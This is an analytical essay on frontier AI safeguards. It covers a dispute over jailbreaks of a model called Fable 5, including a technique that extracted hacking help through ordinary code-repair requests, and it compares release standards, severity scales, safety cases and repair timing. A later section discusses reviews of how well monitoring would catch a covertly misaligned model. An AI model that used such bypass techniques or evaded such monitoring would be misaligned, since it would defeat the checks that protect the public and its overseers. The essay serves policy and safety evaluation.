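Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse its decision. Moussouris, who also signed, argued that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour in the paper, because repairing code and testing the repair is what defenders need a model to do. Moussouris wrote that fellow signatories had not read the paper, so their letter is weak evidence about what Amazon found, though it is good evidence about what defenders need.

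Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agree that both are extraordinarily strong. It also admits that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris was therefore right about the harm to defenders, although this particular technique could be fixed.

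The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it sets no upper limit on the system's vulnerability. If exactly 1% of attempts got through and each was independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. But an attacker who finds this technique blocked will probably try another one.

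### Four standards applied to the same facts

Whether Anthropic should have been free to release Fable 5 depends on the standard.

| Standard | Verdict on June 12 | Verdict on June 30 |
|---|---|---|
| No bypass at all | Fails | Fails, since the technique still sometimes worked and Anthropic expected others |
| No universal jailbreak | Passes, since testers had found none | Passes |
| No uplift beyond other available models | Passes on Anthropic's tests, fails in the officials' view | Passes, as far as anyone has reported |
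| A proof for a defined class of attacks | Fails, since Anthropic offered no proof | Fails |

If WIRED's report is right, officials were asking for safeguards that no one could bypass. The best argument for this demand is that a model that hacks better than nearly all experts could do great damage through a single gap. The demand also prevents a company from explaining a bypass away. It wasn't meant for every chatbot. An administration official told Axios that other models did not count as national security threats because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set.

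The main objection to this standard is that no developer can meet it. Even if a developer did, it couldn't prove that it had, because failed attacks never show that no successful attack exists. Anthropic argued that the standard would halt nearly all new releases. The government itself did not hold to the standard, since it lifted the controls when Anthropic was openly predicting more jailbreaks.

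Requiring developers to rule out only universal jailbreaks is more practical than requiring them to rule out every jailbreak. Serious attacks usually take many steps, and a jailbreak that unblocks only one kind of behaviour leaves the attacker stuck at the steps that need others. Fable 5 passes this standard because thousands of hours of red-teaming before its release found no universal jailbreak. GPT-5.6 would have failed, because the UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before its launch.

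A single answer can cause serious harm if it reveals an unknown flaw in software that millions of people use. Whether an attack counts as universal also depends on the definition. FAR.AI calls an attack universal if its success rate reaches 75% in at least one domain. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) requires the attack to produce the same responses as unrestricted access to the model would. An attack that extracts rough answers to nine in ten questions meets FAR.AI's definition but not the second one.

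Anthropic's defence was mostly about uplift. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws in Amazon's report, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one exploit demonstration. If so, blocking Fable 5 deprived defenders of a tool while taking almost nothing from attackers. This is a strong argument about the outputs in the report.

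It is weaker as an argument about the technique. Amazon's researchers used flaws that were already public or that they had planted, and weaker models may well find those. It matters more what the technique would have got out of Fable 5 on software with a subtle flaw that nobody knew about. Suppose the report covered ten flaws and weaker models found all ten. Even if those ten were a fair sample of everything the technique could find, the binomial limit would allow up to 26% of its finds to be beyond weaker models. Known and planted flaws are probably not a fair sample.

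Anthropic's classifiers face the same difficulty. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find flaws that other models can find, and to refuse to find flaws that only it can find. But a classifier that sees only a request to repair a file can't determine how subtle the file's flaws are. Anthropic therefore adds a "safety margin" by deliberately blocking many requests that are probably harmless. Amazon's technique got into this margin, and Anthropic says it got no further. The officials' concern is most persuasive if such a technique could also find a flaw that only Fable 5 can find. Neither side has published a test of this.

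Of the four kinds of evidence, only a proof does not depend on who searched for attacks. But a proof covers only the attacks it specifies, and in this case they are hard to specify. A certificate against gibberish added to a prompt would not have covered Amazon's technique, which used ordinary requests. Covering it would require an exact rule for distinguishing a test of a repair from an exploit, and the same script can be both. If regulators demanded a proof without naming the class of attacks, developers could choose a class that was easy to prove security against but unimportant to attackers.

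Three of the four standards led to the same verdict on June 30 as on June 12. Only the uplift standard could explain why the government changed its mind, and only if officials were right about what the technique unlocked. They probably settled instead for a standard that isn't in the table, one that requires a developer to fix the bypasses it knows about until outside testers are satisfied. This rule is sensible, but nobody had written it down, so Anthropic couldn't have known before the launch what it would have to show.

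### Grading a jailbreak's severity

After the dispute, Anthropic drew up its draft severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners so that a company and a government could at least agree on how bad a jailbreak is. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors add up the jailbreak's scores on the four axes described earlier: capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability. If the capability gain is zero, as it would be today for the jailbreak in the Log4Shell example, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Assessors may raise the calculated level but may not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow technique had produced one very dangerous output, or if the developer had no quick fix.

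Amazon's technique shows how much depends on the capability score. According to Anthropic, the gain was zero, so the technique gets CJS-0 regardless of the other axes. According to the officials, the gain was above zero, and the other scores could then be high because the technique was simple to use and not hard to think of. The scale would have narrowed the dispute, without settling it, to one question both sides could test: what the technique lets an attacker do that other tools don't.

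Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the scale but object to developers grading their own failures. They propose that an independent expert hear appeals, that the company overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and that it publish how often it does so. Anthropic has promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards for testing before release. If that had fully happened in May, the two sides could have had the argument before hundreds of millions of people had access to the model.

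### A minimum standard and a common one

Under FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a model can be released only if no known or easily discovered combination of common jailbreak techniques can reliably get practical help from it with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues write that passing does not guarantee a secure model. If a model fails, its developer has left out defences that competitors already use and have described in public.

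This is an appropriate use of red-teaming, which can prove that a model is vulnerable but can do little to prove that it is secure. In FAR.AI's July tests, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed, while Fable 5, which had its new classifier by then, passed. As with other fixed lists, a developer can train a model against the listed techniques and leave it vulnerable to others. FAR.AI plans to revise the list and eventually add attacks that adapt to the model's replies.

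The standard also treats all frontier models alike, although a model at Mythos's level may need much more than protection against common jailbreaks. The government, by contrast, cared mainly about the most capable model, but a weakly protected model well below that level can also do harm.

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, proposes requirements that get stricter as a model becomes more useful for biological misuse. Under its seven recommendations, developers would report results on shared benchmarks, including how often they wrongly block harmless requests. They would also report how a model performs once someone has got past its safeguards, and explain how they reassess the safeguards when new findings emerge.

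Another recommendation is to judge each way of offering a model separately. For example, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model, and a single verdict on it would be too lenient for one or too strict for the other. The same applies when a company sells a model through its own website and several cloud providers, each with different safeguards.

GovAI also sketches "safeguard levels" that would combine results on filters, access controls and monitoring to judge whether a deployment can withstand a given kind of attacker. It calls this framework preliminary and notes that current evaluations mostly leave out access controls and monitoring. How the results are combined will matter a great deal, because an attacker would use the route with the weakest filter, while an average would let an excellent filter on another route make up for it.

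### Safety cases

None of these tools shows how much risk remains. A safety case is meant to do that. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) follows a British defence standard and defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The developer starts with a broad claim and breaks it into smaller ones until evidence can support each one.

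Clymer and colleagues wrote an example for a hypothetical chatbot. The example's main claim is that the chatbot adds no more than a set amount of expected harm. The threat model is a "novice" with little relevant experience and under $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

A red team first measures how long it takes to get past the safeguards for a growing number of harmful requests. An "uplift model" then converts that time into risk:

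$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt.$$

Here $a$ is the number of attempts per year, $D$ is the average damage from a successful attempt, $f(t)$ describes how long people keep trying, and $p(t)$ is the chance of success for someone who spends time $t$. Safeguards lower $p(t)$ because attackers spend part of their time getting past them. The uplift is the difference between $R$ with the protected chatbot and $R$ with no chatbot.

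Suppose experts expect 100 attempts a year, of which 90 last one month and 10 last six months.

| Situation | Chance of success in one month | Chance in six months | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 0.1% | 1% | 0.19 |
| Chatbot without safeguards | 1% | 10% | 1.90 |
| Chatbot with safeguards | 0.2% | 3% | 0.48 |

The safeguards cut the chatbot's contribution from 1.71 successes a year to 0.29. A developer whose limit is 0.5 can therefore release the model. But if there are really 200 attempts a year, the contribution is 0.58, which is over the limit. The red team's results are the same in both cases, so the decision depends on the number of attempts, which nobody can measure in advance.

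Expert judgement enters the example at many such points.

| Claim | Evidence offered |
|---|---|
| The red team is at least as able and motivated as novice attackers | Hiring by skill, large payments for success, equal or better resources |
| The test requests represent what attackers would ask | Expert assessment |
| The tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones | A comparison of the two, plus a judgement that more than three answers a day would not help a novice |
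| The estimate of time lost to account bans is cautious | A second red team, plus an expert allowance for illegal methods that testers can't use |
| The number of attempts, their length and the damage are not underestimated | Expert assessment |
| The developer will correct the deployment within a month if risk rises too far | The developer's own policy |

Relying on judgement isn't a fault in itself. People who write building codes also have to decide how strong a storm to plan for. A safety case has the advantage of putting each judgement next to the claim it supports, so a critic can challenge that one judgement. Anthropic and the government shared no such document, so they argued about the whole release.

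Clymer and colleagues describe the uplift model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They say some of its assumptions are false, though developers can make them cautious. But an evaluation so cautious that it keeps raising false alarms burdens companies for no benefit. Their approach is hardest to apply where a few requests can do serious harm or where harm follows within days, so it fits a slow biological project much better than Fable 5's hacking abilities.

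### Limited capability and working safeguards

A safety case can also argue that the model can't do the harm. Google DeepMind calls this an "inability" case, as opposed to one that relies on measures to control a dangerous model. Two such cases can support the same estimate of risk today and very different estimates a few months later. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model can cause some catastrophe and, if it can, a 40% chance that its safeguards fail. The risk is at most 2%. If its successor has the same safeguards but an 80% chance of being able to cause the catastrophe, the limit rises to 32%.

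A review by the evaluation group METR found this kind of dependence on limited capability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers several threats, including misalignment, in which a model pursues harmful aims of its own without an attacker prompting it. The report argues both that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that various safeguards would probably catch them.

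In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing material that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

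The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. The review also concerns misalignment, so it isn't evidence about jailbreaks, but the distinction applies to both. A regulator who reads only that the risk is low cannot tell whether the next model will need better safeguards before its release.

That may happen soon. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much greater access, examined the danger from models that automate AI research. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

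Anthropic can no longer argue that its model is too weak at hacking to be dangerous, since it describes the model underneath Fable 5 as better at hacking than nearly all human experts. It can only argue that the safeguards prevent users from accessing those abilities, or that whatever help gets past the safeguards is available elsewhere. The evidence about Fable 5's safeguards therefore has to be much better than it was for earlier, weaker models.

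### If safeguards only buy time

Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. If so, a release decision should also depend on what happens afterwards, including who can use the jailbreak, whether the company notices it and how long it keeps working.

Identity checks would have made the June dispute less damaging. The order covered only foreign nationals, but it led to a worldwide shutdown because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals. Checks also make bans more effective by making it harder for banned users to open new accounts. But they reduce users' privacy and can exclude honest users who lack the right documents. A determined attacker may use someone else's identity, so Clymer and colleagues propose having a separate red team try to get around the checks.

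Once a company knows who its users are, it can give them different levels of access. Anthropic says it will keep blocking exploit writing and similar work in Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit such work to known good actors. GovAI recommends access programmes for vetted scientists, with closer oversight to offset the looser restrictions. Such programmes partly address Moussouris's complaint about "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders". But Moussouris wants broad access for defenders as fast as possible, and a programme for large organisations does little for a volunteer who maintains widely used software.

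Monitoring has to work even when individual requests look ordinary, as they do in Amazon's technique. A company can look for patterns across a user's requests, such as asking for repairs to many unrelated programs and never using the repairs. To do this, it has to keep customers' data, as Anthropic does for 30 days with Fable 5.

The value of fast repair is easy to calculate under simple assumptions. If new universal jailbreaks appear at random at a rate of $\lambda$ per day, and each stays open for $\tau$ days, the share of the time with at least one open is

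$$1 - e^{-\lambda\tau}.$$

If a new jailbreak appears every 60 days on average, the system is open 39% of the time when repairs take 30 days, but only 1.7% of the time when they take one day. A company that can't make jailbreaks any rarer can therefore still greatly reduce attackers' opportunities by repairing them faster. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer updates its models every 24 hours, pays for reported jailbreaks, and buys them on black markets when the price is low enough for a novice to afford.

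The time $\tau$ is measured from when an attacker finds the jailbreak, which may be long before the developer hears of it. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI, with redacted evidence that the model had given steps for building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Other developers offer rewards but forbid researchers to discuss jailbreaks, even fixed ones. After the dispute, Anthropic opened a channel for reporting hacking jailbreaks in Fable 5 that has no such restriction but pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would pass reports to every affected company and publish how long each takes to fix them. Outsiders could then estimate $\tau$ for each model instead of relying on a company's promise to act quickly.

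How quickly a company must repair its safeguards depends on the harm. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, risk exceeded the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, because novices needed that long to make use of it, so a one-month deadline for repairs was short enough. But an attacker who needs only a single working exploit may get it on the first day, and will still have it after a repair on the second. For harms like that, a company has to rely much more on controlling who can use the model's most dangerous abilities.
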